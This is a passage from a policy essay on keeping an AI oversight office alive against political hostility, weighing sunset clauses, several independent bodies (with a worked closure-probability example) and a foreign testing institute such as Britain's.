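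The law should specify what happens if parliament ignores the review. Under a sunset clause, the office closes unless parliament renews it, so a hostile majority only has to wait. If the law instead requires a review but lets the office continue by default, parliament has to vote to change anything. This suits an office whose supporters are badly organised, though it also lets a useless office continue for longer. The federation's plan is a compromise, authorising the office for five years at first and its core work permanently later.

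Another option is to spread the work among several bodies. Suppose each body has a 3 per cent chance of closing in any year. A single body then has about a 46 per cent chance of closing within 20 years. With three bodies whose closures are independent, the chance that all of them close in that time is just under 10 per cent. Each body would need less protection, and parliament could close a bad one without losing every source of advice.

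In practice, the fates of separate oversight bodies are often connected. Hungary ended the independence of several ombudsmen with one reform, even though each covered a different subject. Overlap also makes it easier to claim that any single body is unnecessary, as Levin did. The bodies would be safer if different institutions controlled them. For example, one could advise parliament, another could test models for the government, and a third could be in another country.

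The foreign body may be the most valuable. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several 2026 models list weaknesses found by Britain's institute and none found by the American centre. The American administration could stop its own centre from publishing, but it did not control the British institute. It does have some control over the institute's access to models, because the companies are American and it has shown that it can put export controls on their models.
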